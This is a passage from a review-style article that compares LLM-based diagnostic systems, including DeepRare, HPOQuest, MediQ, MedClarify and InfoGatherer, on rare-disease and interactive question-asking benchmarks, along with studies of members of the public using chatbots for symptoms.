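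A central model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, reads all this and drafts a list of five diseases. The system looks up each disease on the list, and the central model checks whether it fits the patient. If the model rejects all five, the process starts again with more search results. Otherwise, the model produces a ranked list with reasons and references.

Given each patient's full list of findings, DeepRare put the right disease first in 57.2 percent of cases, averaged over seven public collections, compared with 33.4 percent for the best competing method and 27.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3 alone. This average gives a collection of 40 patients as much weight as one of 2,283. If every patient counts equally, DeepRare's figure is about 44 percent and DeepSeek-V3's is about 28 percent, which is still a large gain.

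DeepRare also did better than five experienced rare-disease physicians on 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital, diagnosing 64.4 percent correctly against their 54.6 percent. The physicians could search the internet, but like DeepRare, they had only a list of HPO terms for each case. Zhao and colleagues started with 200 cases and left out those the physicians considered too incomplete to diagnose, although these are the patients a doctor in a clinic would most need to question.

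Much of the gain on some collections came from the bank of earlier cases. On a collection of 40 patients called MME, GPT-4o alone put the right disease first in 2.5 percent of cases, and adding similar cases raised this to 62.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues had removed identical cases from the bank, but very similar ones remained for this collection. For about 150 patients whose diseases were not in the bank, the full system raised accuracy from 26 to 37 percent. That smaller gain is a better guide to how DeepRare would do with a disease that has no earlier case in its bank.

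Converting a record to HPO terms can also lose information. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, RaDaR, on records from a Beijing hospital. RaDaR listed the right disease among its first five for 67 percent of patients when given the full record, but for 35 percent when given only HPO terms. At three hospitals, DeepRare scored 21 to 35 percentage points lower than the full-text version of RaDaR.

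Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the correct disease was not among DeepRare's top five. DeepRare had reasoned from false facts or misused the retrieved evidence in only 5 percent of these cases. It had given findings the wrong weight in 41 percent and had chosen a disease that closely resembles the correct one in 38.5 percent. One newborn with high blood ammonia had a deficiency of the enzyme CPS1, but DeepRare ranked a related disorder, OTC deficiency, first. A urine test for orotic acid often distinguishes the two, but the input did not include that result, and a literature search could not have supplied it. Zhao and colleagues have built a module that questions the patient, but they had no suitable data to test it on.

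### Three findings and up to 20 questions

In *HPOQuest*, Zaripova, Navab and colleagues (2026) did test asking questions, and they gave their system much less to start with. They kept three findings from each patient's record, which typically held between 9 and 17. They chose the two that appear in the fewest disease profiles and picked the third at random from the rest. This starting set is more specific than most first complaints, since a patient is more likely to mention tiredness than a rare eye sign. HPOQuest could then ask about up to 20 other findings, in rounds of at most eight.

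It scores every disease in its catalogue by how well the disease fits the confirmed findings:

score(d) = Σ w(h) × log P(h | d)

Here P(h | d) is how often finding h occurs in disease d, and w(h) is a weight, normally 1 but 0.7 for a starting finding that appears in more than 2 percent of disease profiles. If the catalogue gives no frequency, the system assumes 50 percent. It then scales the scores to add up to one. With all weights at 1, this is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities, so a disease known from a dozen patients has the same prior probability as one known from thousands.

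The calculation also differs from Bayes' rule because only a "yes" changes the scores. Suppose the starting findings give disease A a probability of 78 percent and disease B 22 percent, and the next finding occurs in 80 percent of patients with A and 10 percent of those with B. A "yes" raises A to 97 percent. A "no" should lower A to 44 percent, but HPOQuest leaves it at 78. The model that writes the final diagnosis still receives the negative answers.

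The first possible questions are the HPO terms just below the three starting findings and those beside them in the hierarchy. A language model adds some broad categories that the starting findings do not cover, but it does not choose the questions that follow. A formula does that, by giving each possible question a score:

question score = Σ (1 + 4 × share of d) × P(h | d) × rarity of h × boost

The sum runs over the 50 leading diseases. Rarity is higher for findings that appear in fewer disease profiles. The boost triples a disease's contribution if the finding occurs in at least 55 percent of patients with that disease but in no more than 2 percent of all profiles. Zaripova and colleagues call this policy candidate-anchored rarity (CAR).

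The formula adds up contributions from many diseases, so a finding that most of the leading candidates share can score higher than one that separates them. Favoring shared findings makes some sense in a system where only a "yes" counts, but a "yes" that fits every candidate equally well doesn't change their order.

A "yes" also lets the system ask about the more specific terms below the finding. So does a partial yes, which means that the record contains a more specific version of the finding. A "no" removes the term and everything below it. If the questions stop producing confirmations or the ranking stays too uncertain, the system can switch once to branches that contain none of the starting findings.

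HPOQuest stops asking questions after 20, but it can stop earlier if at least four findings are confirmed and the uncertainty among the ten leading diseases has fallen to roughly that of a choice between two equally likely ones. The early-stopping rule ignores every disease below tenth place, so HPOQuest can stop even when the correct disease is not among the ten. It then searches the web and a database of case reports, and a language model ranks 12 candidates and may add others.

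### A patient with Poretti–Boltshauser syndrome

Zaripova and colleagues illustrate the process with a patient who had Poretti–Boltshauser syndrome, a genetic disorder of the cerebellum. As the answers came in, competing diagnoses dropped out and the right one rose to first place.

Poretti-Boltshauser syndrome is a good test of retrieval because few doctors will have seen a case. Moon, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of the Ocular Phenotype and Correlation with Genotype*, found detailed reports on only 51 patients. The syndrome is also easy to mistake for Joubert syndrome. According to *Identification of LAMA1 mutations ends diagnostic odyssey and has prognostic implications*, both can cause ataxia, intellectual disability and ocular motor apraxia (difficulty moving the eyes at will). *Poretti-Boltshauser Syndrome in a Toddler* explains that the pattern on a brain scan, including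 cysts in the cerebellum, helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a record starts with those three shared findings. A question about an abnormally shaped cerebellum gets a partial yes because the record lists cysts. This opens the more specific terms below it, and a "yes" to cysts favors Poretti–Boltshauser. A question about kidney disease, which can occur in Joubert syndrome, gets a "no". This closes the kidney branch but does not lower Joubert's score.

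Answering the question about cysts, however, requires a brain scan, and a small child may need sedation for one. HPOQuest counts this as one question, the same as asking a parent about the child's breathing, so its limit of 20 questions is a poor measure of time, expense or discomfort.

### Asking compared with searching

Zaripova and colleagues used four cohorts. The MME and LIRICAL cases come from published papers. Researchers submitted the RAMEDIS cases, which involve metabolic diseases. The HMS patients attended the clinic in Hannover that Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) studied in *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?* Because the clinic treats rare inflammatory diseases, its patients are probably the closest of the four cohorts to the woman with tiredness and sore joints.

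Two other systems received the same three findings but could not ask questions. One was DeepRare without its bank of earlier cases, and the other was a language model with web search. All three systems used Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the percentage of patients for whom each system ranked the right disease first or among its first five.

| Cohort (patients) | DeepRare, first | Web search, first | HPOQuest, first | DeepRare, top five | Web search, top five | HPOQuest, top five |
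|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| HMS (88) | 12.5 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 25.0 |
| LIRICAL (370) | 28.6 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 39.2 | 39.5 | 45.1 |
| RAMEDIS (624) | 33.2 | 29.8 | 27.6 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 49.0 |

On MME, HPOQuest's first diagnosis was right for 14 patients, compared with two for DeepRare and one for web search. But on HMS it was right for two fewer patients than web search, and on RAMEDIS for 35 fewer than DeepRare. Over all 1,122 patients, HPOQuest ranked the right disease first for 306, DeepRare for 326 and web search for 303. HPOQuest included the right disease in its top five for 515 patients, more than DeepRare (472) or web search (502).

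The records contained useful information beyond the three findings. When DeepRare received the full list of findings instead of three, its first-place accuracy rose by 11 to 13 points in every cohort. HPOQuest's questions could have uncovered many of the same findings, but its accuracy exceeded three-finding DeepRare's by that much only on MME.

On MME, HPOQuest even did better than DeepRare, which scored 17.5 percent with the full list of findings. Zaripova and colleagues conclude that a few informative findings can be more useful than the complete record. But HPOQuest also gives its final model a list of 12 diseases from the catalogues that match the findings. The researchers did not test HPOQuest with this list and no questions, so retrieval may explain part of the gain on MME.

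### When the true disease starts near the top

Zaripova and colleagues also split the patients by whether the true disease was among the first 15 candidates in Orphanet that matched the three starting findings. It was there for only 204 of the 1,122 patients, a candidate coverage of 18 percent. Combining their figures for the four cohorts gives these percentages:

| True disease in the first 15 | Patients | DeepRare, first | Web search, first | HPOQuest, first | DeepRare, top five | Web search, top five | HPOQuest, top five |
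|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 204 | 41 | 41 | 43 | 65 | 73 | 86 |
| No | 918 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 37 | 38 | 37 |

HPOQuest had a clear advantage only when the true disease already ranked near the top, and it mainly helped move that disease into the top five. This fits its formula for choosing questions, which considers the findings of the 50 highest-ranked diseases. A disease ranked 200th therefore has little influence on which questions are chosen.

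HPOQuest's advantage was largest for the nine MME patients in the first group. It ranked the right disease first for seven of them, while DeepRare did so for none, even with the full list of findings. But the right disease was already near the top of the candidate list before HPOQuest asked anything, so the list alone might have been enough for these patients. On RAMEDIS, even in this group, HPOQuest ranked the right disease first for only 40 percent of patients, compared with 46 percent for DeepRare.

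*GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the effects of more retrieved evidence and better findings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received two to four deliberately vague findings and a fixed list of candidate diseases, typically 69. Its score was the average of 1 divided by the true disease's rank, so a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.247 with the vague findings and 0.313 when the researchers replaced them with the specific findings behind them. When the researchers kept the vague findings and added a card of evidence about each candidate, it scored 0.219, a drop from 0.247 that could be due to chance. The cards did help the model rank the true disease above its closest look-alikes, raising its success rate from 69 to 77 percent.

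LIRICAL, an older program that calculates likelihood ratios, scored 0.502 on the same test without a language model. Neither DeepRare's evaluation nor HPOQuest's compared the system with LIRICAL on findings alone. That is a serious omission, because Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that older programs of this kind still diagnose rare diseases better than language models.

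### Four ways to choose the next question

Zaripova and colleagues tried three other ways of choosing questions and kept the rest of HPOQuest the same. In the first, a language model picked from the available terms. The second used expected information gain, and the third combined the rankings from information gain and CAR. The table shows how often, in percent, the right disease ranked first.

| Cohort | CAR | Language model | Information gain | Combined |
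|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 35.0 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 35.0 |
| HMS | 15.9 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| LIRICAL | 28.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 26.5 |
| RAMEDIS | 27.6 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 29.0 |

No policy was best on every dataset, and across all patients each got between 305 and 315 first diagnoses right. On RAMEDIS, every policy did worse than DeepRare did without asking questions, so the choice of policy does not explain why asking failed there.

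The test may have put information gain at a disadvantage. That method ranks questions by what either answer would reveal, but in HPOQuest a "no" leaves the disease scores unchanged, so questions useful mainly for ruling out a disease lose most of their value. The assumed frequency of 50 percent also makes many findings look equally common in different diseases, which hides differences that a question could use to tell those diseases apart.

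### Answers taken from a record

A program, not a patient or doctor, answered these questions by checking each one against the patient's recorded findings, and it treated any missing finding as a "no". But a finding may be missing either because the doctor looked and found nothing or because nobody looked. If the record for a child with Poretti–Boltshauser syndrome left out the brain scan, HPOQuest would get a "no" about the cerebellum and rule out the branch containing the correct diagnosis. A real clinician could say that the child had not yet had a scan.

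In other ways the simulation was too easy. The program never misunderstood a question or gave an unreliable answer. People who publish cases also know the diagnosis when they decide which findings to report, so their records may favor the characteristic ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) describes how a system can also score too well if the patient's findings and the disease's profile come from the same publication. This could have happened with MME and LIRICAL, and it would help HPOQuest in particular because it relies heavily on disease profiles.

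MME, the only cohort with a large gain, is also the smallest. Its 40 patients have only 17 diseases among them, so a system that recognizes one disease can diagnose several patients correctly. Zaripova and colleagues also tried only one set of three starting findings per patient, and another set might have given a different result.

The model was small, old for 2026 and compressed. A stronger one might recognize more diseases from three findings and gain less from asking questions, or it might make better use of the answers. Newer models do much better, at least with full lists of findings. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first for 58.6 percent of the LIRICAL patients when given a written diagnostic procedure and public search tools, compared with 35.1 percent without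 them. Patients who had gone undiagnosed after a standard workup were much harder to diagnose. With an adapted procedure, GPT-5.3 ranked the right disease first for only 20.4 percent of 515 such patients, about four points more than it did alone.

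## What happens when models are told they may ask

HPOQuest used a formula to choose its questions about rare diseases. An ordinary chatbot has no such formula, so it has to decide whether to ask, what to ask and when to stop. The simplest approach is to tell the model that it may ask questions, but when Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tried this in *MediQ*, accuracy fell.

### Permission to ask

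MediQ splits a consultation between two language models. The Patient holds the full record and answers questions. The Expert starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, plus a multiple-choice question about the case. At each turn, the Expert either asks the Patient a question or picks an answer.

A simulated patient has to say only what its record supports. When the Patient answered freely, the record supported only 56 percent of its statements. Li and colleagues therefore split each record into individual facts and had the Patient reply by selecting the relevant ones, which raised the supported share to 89 percent.

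The cases came from licensing-exam questions and 140 dermatology records. The Experts were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, all long since surpassed by newer models. When the prompt didn't mention questions, these models always answered immediately. When it let them ask, their accuracy was on average 11.3 percent lower than when they answered from the same opening information. GPT-3.5 fell from 45.6 to 42.2 percent on the exam cases. Llama 3 70B lost about three points on the exam cases but gained one on the dermatology cases.

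In most cases, the models still asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that were not in the record. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph. Accuracy rose 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the score without questions. The answers had therefore contained useful information, but the model used it poorly when it came as a conversation.

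The main remedy was a separate abstention step. Before each turn, the Expert rates its confidence three times on a five-point scale, explaining each rating, and the system averages the ratings. If the average falls below a threshold, the Expert must ask a question instead of answering.

With this step, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 22.3 percent higher in relative terms than with simple permission to ask. The step closed about half the accuracy gap between answering from the opening information and answering from the full record. Llama 3 70B gained much less on the exam cases. It scored 58.5 percent with no questions, 60.9 percent with the best abstention step and 84.7 percent with the full record, so asking closed less than a tenth of its gap. These results are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues report the best of several thresholds.

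The written explanation mainly improved the model's questions, not its judgment of when to ask them. In one case, the model noted that the patient had not mentioned any history of liver disease, then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

### Five candidates and five questions

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more help choosing the question. The model writes several possible questions, and a formula picks one.

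First, the model lists five candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each. For the 45-year-old woman with tiredness and sore joints, it might put rheumatoid arthritis first, followed by osteoarthritis, lupus, psoriatic arthritis and hepatitis.

The system then writes four questions, each meant to find evidence against rheumatoid arthritis and for one of the other four diseases. It uses a fifth question to check for diseases not on the list. Asking about tick bites, for example, could bring Lyme disease into consideration. This lets the system recover when its first list omits the right disease, which the other four questions would rarely allow.

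To choose among the five questions, the model predicts how its list would change after a "yes" and after a "no". The system then scores each question:

score = 0.5 × information gain + 0.35 × difference + 0.15 × spread

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty. Difference measures how far apart the "yes" and "no" lists are in the International Classification of Diseases, so a question that separates joint disease from infection scores higher than one that separates two kinds of arthritis. Spread is higher when confidence scores stay more even across the list, which discourages the system from settling on one disease too soon.

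The information gain term gives "yes" and "no" equal weight however unlikely one of them is, so it overrates questions where one answer is rare but would greatly change the probabilities. Suppose rheumatoid arthritis is 90 percent likely and lupus 10 percent, and a certain rash occurs in 30 percent of patients with lupus but in none with rheumatoid arthritis. Only 3 in 100 such patients would say yes. Asking about the rash has an expected gain of 0.11 bits, but the formula's equal weights give 0.28.

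After the patient replies, the system updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A disease newly added to the list starts with the average probability of those already there, so new evidence can raise it. The system stops after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis has a probability above 97 percent or is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the second.

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify with Llama 3.3 70B on 469 cases, giving it only the patient's demographic details and main symptom. A simulated patient answered its questions using the full case. On average, MedClarify put the right diagnosis first in about 43 percent of cases, compared with about 17 percent for the same model answering at once. The error rate fell by 26.9 percentage points, from about 83 to 57 percent, a relative reduction of 32 percent. The study's introduction reports a reduction of about 48 percent,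 but that figure seems to come from dividing the drop by MedClarify's error rate instead of the original one.

This comparison mostly shows that it helps to learn more about the patient, since the baseline had only one symptom and could not ask for more. A fairer baseline is the same model asking questions without the formula. It was right in about 38 percent of cases, so MedClarify's method of choosing questions and updating added 5.7 points. MedClarify also asked slightly fewer questions, averaging 9.0 rather than 9.8. With the stronger GPT-5.1 on the cases taken from MediQ, the gain was only 2.3 points, or about three patients out of 129.

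Even without the formula, asking helped much more here than in MediQ. One likely reason is that these models had to name a disease without answer options, so they could get little right from the opening information alone. They also asked nearly ten questions per case, whereas MediQ's models usually asked none.

In one case, a 50-year-old man had had severe lower chest pain for an hour. Without the formula, the model asked ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify also asked ten, including whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis. A real patient with that complaint should go to an emergency department before answering any of these questions. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate whether the questions were safe or appropriate.

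### Correct answers from the opening information

A model can also get a case right without asking anything useful. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only the opening information and answer options from MediQ's cases, and did not let it ask questions. It answered 58 to 69 percent of cases correctly, depending on the set of cases, compared with 86 to 91 percent when it had full information.

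A system that asked five pointless questions and then guessed could therefore score about 60 percent. A system that scored 65 percent might have asked good questions, or might only have guessed slightly better.

Huang and colleagues propose a second measure, final sufficiency, the share of conversations in which the model obtains enough facts to leave only one possible answer, whichever answer it gives. They also present each problem several times with the same opening but different hidden answers. If the woman's opening complaint appeared once with rheumatoid arthritis as the answer and once with lupus, a model that always guessed rheumatoid arthritis would be right only half the time.

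On logic problems, the tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost always recognized that something was missing. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right two facts in more than 40 percent of problems, or exactly the right three in more than 20 percent. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

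This is limited evidence about diagnosis because Huang and colleagues measured final sufficiency on problems in logic, arithmetic and gene regulation, where fixed rules determine the answer. In a clinic, several diseases usually remain possible even after a thorough history, so whether the model has enough information depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Still, a model that underestimates how much information is missing will tend to stop asking too soon, which fits the early answers Fang and colleagues found in MINT.

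The medical part of the test used decision trees from guidelines and textbooks. For pelvic pain, for example, whether the pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models did best when they obtained all the necessary facts, and among the conversations where they did, those that followed the tree's order ended in the right answer more often. Order may not have caused the whole difference, since a model that already understands a case is more likely both to ask in the right order and to answer correctly.

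Huang and colleagues also put all the decision trees in the prompt, which is roughly what a perfect search would do. Accuracy rose substantially, but the order of the models' questions still mattered. The models also still made mistakes, so finding the right guideline doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

In a separate test based on Twenty Questions, several models received the same completed conversation, and each had to name the hidden object. Their accuracy differed, so some failures that look like poor questioning are failures to use the answers. The models also ruled out most possibilities early but had trouble distinguishing the last few similar ones, much as Hou and Hu's models had trouble with similar syndromes.

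### Deciding, asking and deferring on the same evidence

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu tested whether recent models agree on when to ask. They used 50 synthetic patients covering 49 diseases and showed each patient at four levels of evidence (25, 50, 75 and 100 percent), which made 200 evidence states. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra received the same evidence and the same list of possible diseases. Each model had to give a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician, without being told whether any evidence was still hidden.

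At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92 percent of cases once it had three-quarters of the evidence. GPT deferred more often than Gemini. Qwen asked in 80 percent of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence and in 50 percent when it had all of it, compared with 6 and 2 percent for the other two models with all the evidence. Some of the variation may come from the settings, because Yang and Wu turned off GPT's extra reasoning but left the other models at their defaults.

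Asking for more when the record is exhausted can be reasonable. Qwen had no information showing that the record was complete, and the recorded findings may not have settled the diagnosis. But a system built on Qwen would need a rule for ending a conversation when the patient has nothing more to add.

If evidence remained when Qwen asked, it could choose one question from a list of those with hidden answers. It then had to diagnose or defer. Yang and Wu compared each chosen question with one drawn at random from the same list:

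| Result in 105 cases | Chosen question | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 71 (67.62%) | 60 (57.14%) |
| Right diagnosis | 46 (43.81%) | 40 (38.10%) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 (23.81%) | 20 (19.05%) |
| Deferred | 34 (32.38%) | 45 (42.86%) |

The chosen questions seem to have made Qwen give a diagnosis more often than the random ones did, but the difference of about 10 points is inconclusive. One statistical test put it just above zero, and another fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The evidence that the chosen questions improved accuracy is weaker still. With them, Qwen gave 11 more diagnoses, a net increase of six right and five wrong. Under the earlier illustrative penalties of 5 for a wrong diagnosis and 1 for a deferral, the total penalty would be 159 for the chosen questions and 145 for the random ones.

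In 24 of the 105 cases, the random draw picked the same question as Qwen. If a deferral counts as better than a wrong diagnosis but worse than a right one, Qwen's question led to a better outcome than the random question in 16 of the other 81 cases, a worse one in 16 and an equivalent one in 49. The comparison used only one random draw per case, so it could have missed a modest benefit from Qwen's choice of question.

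Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It gave 105 right diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask or defer, it gave 78 right and 30 wrong. With these added options, Qwen correctly diagnosed 15 cases on which it had abstained, but it no longer correctly diagnosed 43 cases that it had got right with two options. Part of this loss may come from 25 cases in which Qwen asked for evidence that did not exist, because the test then ended without a diagnosis. A real system could tell the model that no more information was available and let it answer.

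Permission to ask reduced the number of right answers in both the 2024 and 2026 results. MediQ's models rarely asked, while Qwen asked so often that it failed to give diagnoses it could have made.

### Longer conversations and better questions

Letting a model ask more questions soon stops improving its diagnoses. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated patients from the records of a Chinese hospital and from intensive-care records in Boston. Several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek R1, took a history and ranked the likely diseases after either 10 or 20 questions. None did significantly better with 20 questions than with 10, and many did worse.

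The researchers' own system, which adds models trained on hospital records to Qwen 2.5, gained very little from the extra questions. The share of cases in which it ranked the right disease first rose from 50 to 51 percent for the Chinese patients and from 31 to 32 percent for the intensive-care patients. A patient's history provides limited information, and intensive-care diagnoses often depend on tests that no patient could describe.

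Ling found larger gains when models could also request examinations and test results. Going from three requests to twelve raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 33.1 to 52.5 percent, still well below its accuracy when given just three facts chosen in hindsight. A quarter of its requests were for information it already had, and another 16 percent returned nothing.

The gap arose because the model had difficulty predicting which result would matter, not because it worded its requests badly. Ling also gave the model a menu of available evidence without the results, so that it only had to choose. In that experiment, accuracy after three requests was 31.7 percent both with and without the menu, compared with 75.0 percent for facts chosen in hindsight.

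The best response to a failed request depended on why it had failed. After a model repeated an earlier request, its next request found something new 50 percent of the time if it switched to another kind of evidence and 17 percent if it didn't. After a request that found nothing, the next one found something new 65 percent of the time if the model stayed with the same kind of evidence and 28 percent if it switched. These are associations, but they suggest that a simple rule against repeating requests could save several turns.

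A model that knows the diagnosis may still not ask for the findings that support it. In *DiagTrace*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the final diagnosis and asked them to recover the documented findings from 225 published cases. With up to 15 turns, the models recovered 58 to 67 percent of the findings. The models were Kimi K2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was among the strongest available.

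Recovery was low partly because the documented findings included treatments and later outcomes, which the models seldom requested and which a doctor would not need to make the diagnosis. But the models also often skipped the physical examination. When a report contained examination findings, they asked for them in only 25 to 42 percent of cases.

Wang and colleagues compared the models with a fixed checklist that made the same requests for every patient. With the same number of turns, the models recovered 2 to 21 percentage points more of the findings than the checklist did. The advantage was statistically reliable for Gemini and Kimi, but not for GPT or Claude. The comparison covered only 16 cases. The checklist was also untuned, so a better one might have come closer. In DynamicDx, too, a fixed list of tests did almost as well as the tests the model chose.

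A good list of candidate diseases may help more than a longer conversation. Sun and colleagues gave the models ten possible diseases, always including the right one, before the conversation began. DeepSeek R1 then diagnosed 43 percent of the intensive-care cases correctly by asking questions, compared with 38 percent when it read the complete record without a list. They conclude that models can plan their questions acceptably once they are given the diseases to consider. But the list was a strong hint, and a real search would sometimes omit the right disease.

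Their trained system had to produce its own list. Its questions recovered 67 percent of the history of the present illness in the Chinese records, compared with 60 percent for Qwen 2.5 alone. Its first diagnosis was right in 49 percent of those cases, compared with 34 percent for Qwen. This is a large gain in accuracy for a small difference in the history recovered, so much of the gain probably came from the model trained to turn histories into diagnoses.

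### Letting documents suggest the question

Retrieval can show a model which findings are worth asking about. *INFOGATHERER* draws its questions from a network that it builds out of textbook passages. It first retrieves passages for each possible answer to a case, then searches again for each finding that those passages connect to the answer. The network's layers lead from the possible answers down to things a patient can report.

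For each link in the map, the model reads the relevant passages and rates how strongly they support that link. Textbook wording is often tentative, as in joint stiffness that "may indicate" rheumatoid arthritis, and in such cases the system can leave most of the belief unassigned. It also treats conflicts between passages as additional uncertainty.

The system weights each possible reply by its likelihood when scoring a question, unlike MedClarify, which weights replies equally. It first favors questions that break up groups of diagnoses, then those that separate individual ones. In the test, it needed 85 percent confidence to commit to a diagnosis and had at most 15 turns.

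The researchers tested the system on 1,273 medical exam questions with a simulated patient. The table gives the results with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Uncertainty of Thoughts is an earlier method that simulates the next few turns before choosing a question.

| Method | Right answer (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Model freely asks or answers | 41.6 | 2.1 |
| MediQ-style abstention step | 59.1 | 10.7 |
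| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 63.8 | 7.6 |
| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 67.5 | 8.3 |
| InfoGatherer | 69.3 | 7.4 |
| InfoGatherer with reference text written by the model | 74.6 | 7.7 |

InfoGatherer was more accurate than the MediQ-style system and needed about three fewer turns. But real textbooks don't explain the gain, because accuracy rose another 5.3 points when the model wrote its own reference text instead of using retrieved passages (last row). On legal questions, accuracy was slightly higher with retrieved documents (66.5 percent) than with model-written text (64.1 percent). For common medical knowledge, the benefit seems to come from organizing what the model already knows into a map of findings. Retrieval might still matter for rare diseases or new guidelines, which were not tested separately.

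These scores also have the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified, because the model is given the answer options from the start. Some of the exam questions don't depend on the patient. The researchers give the example of a question about normal pressures in the heart's right ventricle, which a model can answer without asking the patient anything.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Knowledge to Care*, use a ready-made knowledge graph instead of building a map from passages. Their system, KG-Followup, first has a language model write questions from its own knowledge and pick out the symptoms and diseases in the patient's message. It then searches the graph around each of these for medical concepts that several of them share. For example, if tiredness and joint pain are both linked to skin rashes, the system can ask the woman about rashes.

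KG-Followup also derives questions from a differential diagnosis. The model lists best-case and worst-case diagnoses, and the system searches the graph for short paths from each symptom to each diagnosis. It uses the concepts along these paths to generate more questions. Finally, it merges overlapping questions.

For a 35-year-old man with sharp stomach pains and gas, the model's own first questions covered nausea, vomiting and changes in bowel movements. The graph added a question about unintentional weight loss, which was also on the reference list for that case.

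Sun, Yu and their colleagues measured the share of such reference questions that the system's questions covered. With Claude Sonnet and 20 questions per case, coverage on their own benchmark rose from 64 percent without the graph to 72 percent with it, and to 77 percent when the prompt also included examples of difficult cases. On a second benchmark, with 40 questions per case, coverage rose from 72 to 81 percent with the graph. Each comparison used the same number of questions with and without the graph, so the gains did not come from asking more questions.

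The evaluation does not include any answers or diagnoses. The system writes all its questions at once, so it can't drop one that an earlier answer has made pointless. There is also no penalty for asking too many. The reference lists contain about five questions per case on the first benchmark and nine on the second, so most of the system's 20 or 40 questions match nothing on them. With the illustrative penalty of 0.25 per question, asking 20 would lose as many points as a wrong diagnosis. A doctor could pick a few useful questions from the system's list before seeing the patient, but a chatbot would need a way to choose among them.

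## Results with members of the public and clinic patients

In most of the questioning experiments so far, a program played the patient and answered from a complete record. Real patients choose what to mention and often don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague or misframed complaint and a problem that a clinician can work with. Many people now take such complaints to a chatbot first. In a poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 percent of US adults reported using a chatbot for health information, and 41 percent of those users said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor.

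### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for a randomized experiment run from Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, including gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

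Participants acted as the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

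When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2 percent. The control group did about as well on level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in somewhat under half of cases.

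The transcripts show that accuracy fell both during the conversation and after it. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with participants, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the scenario directly. Participants' answers then included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did.

### What participants left out and what models did not ask

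Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, the participant never did.

One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All three details could have pointed to gallstones, and the participant could have supplied them if asked, because they were in the scenario.

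In another pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the person sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, so asking the other about its onset might have helped. But a severe headache with a stiff neck already calls for urgent assessment, so the model had enough information to send both people for care without asking.

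The 30 transcripts don't show how often the models asked questions, but *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined the models' side of the conversation in 12 of the longest transcripts from the same experiment. Two experts rated these transcripts with an instrument designed to assess how medical school applicants talk to patients. The models were polite but structured the conversations badly. In particular, the experts rarely saw them ask targeted questions at the right time.

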